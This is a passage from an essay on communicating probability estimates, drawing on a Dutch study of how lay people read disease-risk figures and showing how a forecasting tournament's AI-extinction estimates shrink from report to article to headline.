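This doesn't fully answer them, because they want officials to stop relying on the estimates in any form, including vaguer words. But an official who ignores the estimates still has to decide how much effort the risk deserves, and that decision implies some view of its size. If the view stays unstated, nobody can ask what it is based on. Numbers therefore seem worth keeping as a record of what people believe and how much they disagree, though not as a measurement that could settle a policy dispute.

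### When numbers don't sink in

Readers can also find numbers meaningless. Damman, Bogaerts and colleagues (2017), in *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, watched 16 Dutch people use an online calculator that estimated their risk of heart disease, diabetes or kidney disease over the next seven years. Participants looked at the numbers longest, but relied on what they already believed. A woman with a 12% risk said it meant nothing to her because she was never ill. People with risks of up to 23% saw no reason to worry.

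The calculator also put each risk into words. When asked to write down their results straight afterwards, 14 of the 16 participants gave the correct percentage, but only five remembered the verbal label. Several changed "slightly elevated" to "small" or "light", which turned a mild warning into reassurance. One woman combined the percentage with the time period, writing her 5% risk over seven years as "5 out of 7".

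The study had 16 participants, most of them women and all interested in health websites, so the exact counts mean little, but it doesn't support the idea that people who struggle with numbers would be better off with words. Dhami and Mandel reach the same conclusion from larger studies, in which less numerate people also had more trouble interpreting phrases. In Mandel and Irwin's trial, too, people with lower numeracy agreed less with the official scale. The Dutch participants couldn't tell whether 12% was high. Comparing it with a familiar risk might help, although the calculator did show the risk of a healthy person of the same age, and participants barely looked at it.

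### One estimate at three lengths

The tournament's results show how much of an estimate can fit into a report, an article and a headline. A careless headline, such as "Experts warn AI could wipe out humanity", gives the event and a vague source but omits the number, the deadline and the basis for the estimate.

A report has room for nearly everything:

> In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting other events, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less. These are personal judgments, with no similar past events to check them against.

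A news article may have room for only two sentences:

> In a 2022 tournament, the typical AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical forecaster with a strong track record put it at about 0.4%.

A headline has to choose:

> Typical AI expert's guess: 3% risk AI wipes out humanity by 2100

| Part | Report | Article | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction caused by AI | Kept | Kept |
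| Deadline | By 2100 | Kept | Kept |
| Whose estimate | AI experts and superforecasters | Both groups | AI experts only |
| Number or range | Both medians and how far estimates varied | Both medians | One median |
| Basis | Personal judgment, with no past events to check it against | "Judged" | "Guess" |

The question had no condition to leave out of the headline. The headline is 64 characters long, the same length as the shortest summaries in the experiment by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. "Guess" may annoy forecasters who spent months on the question, but "estimate" would take more space and sound more like a calculation.

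The headline's main weakness is leaving out the superforecasters, whose typical figure was about an eighth as high. "Experts put AI extinction risk by 2100 at 0.4% to 3%" would be shorter and include both groups, but readers would take it for a range the experts agreed on, even though a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Naming one group and giving its median is less complete but easier to interpret correctly, as long as the article's first paragraph gives the other group's figure.
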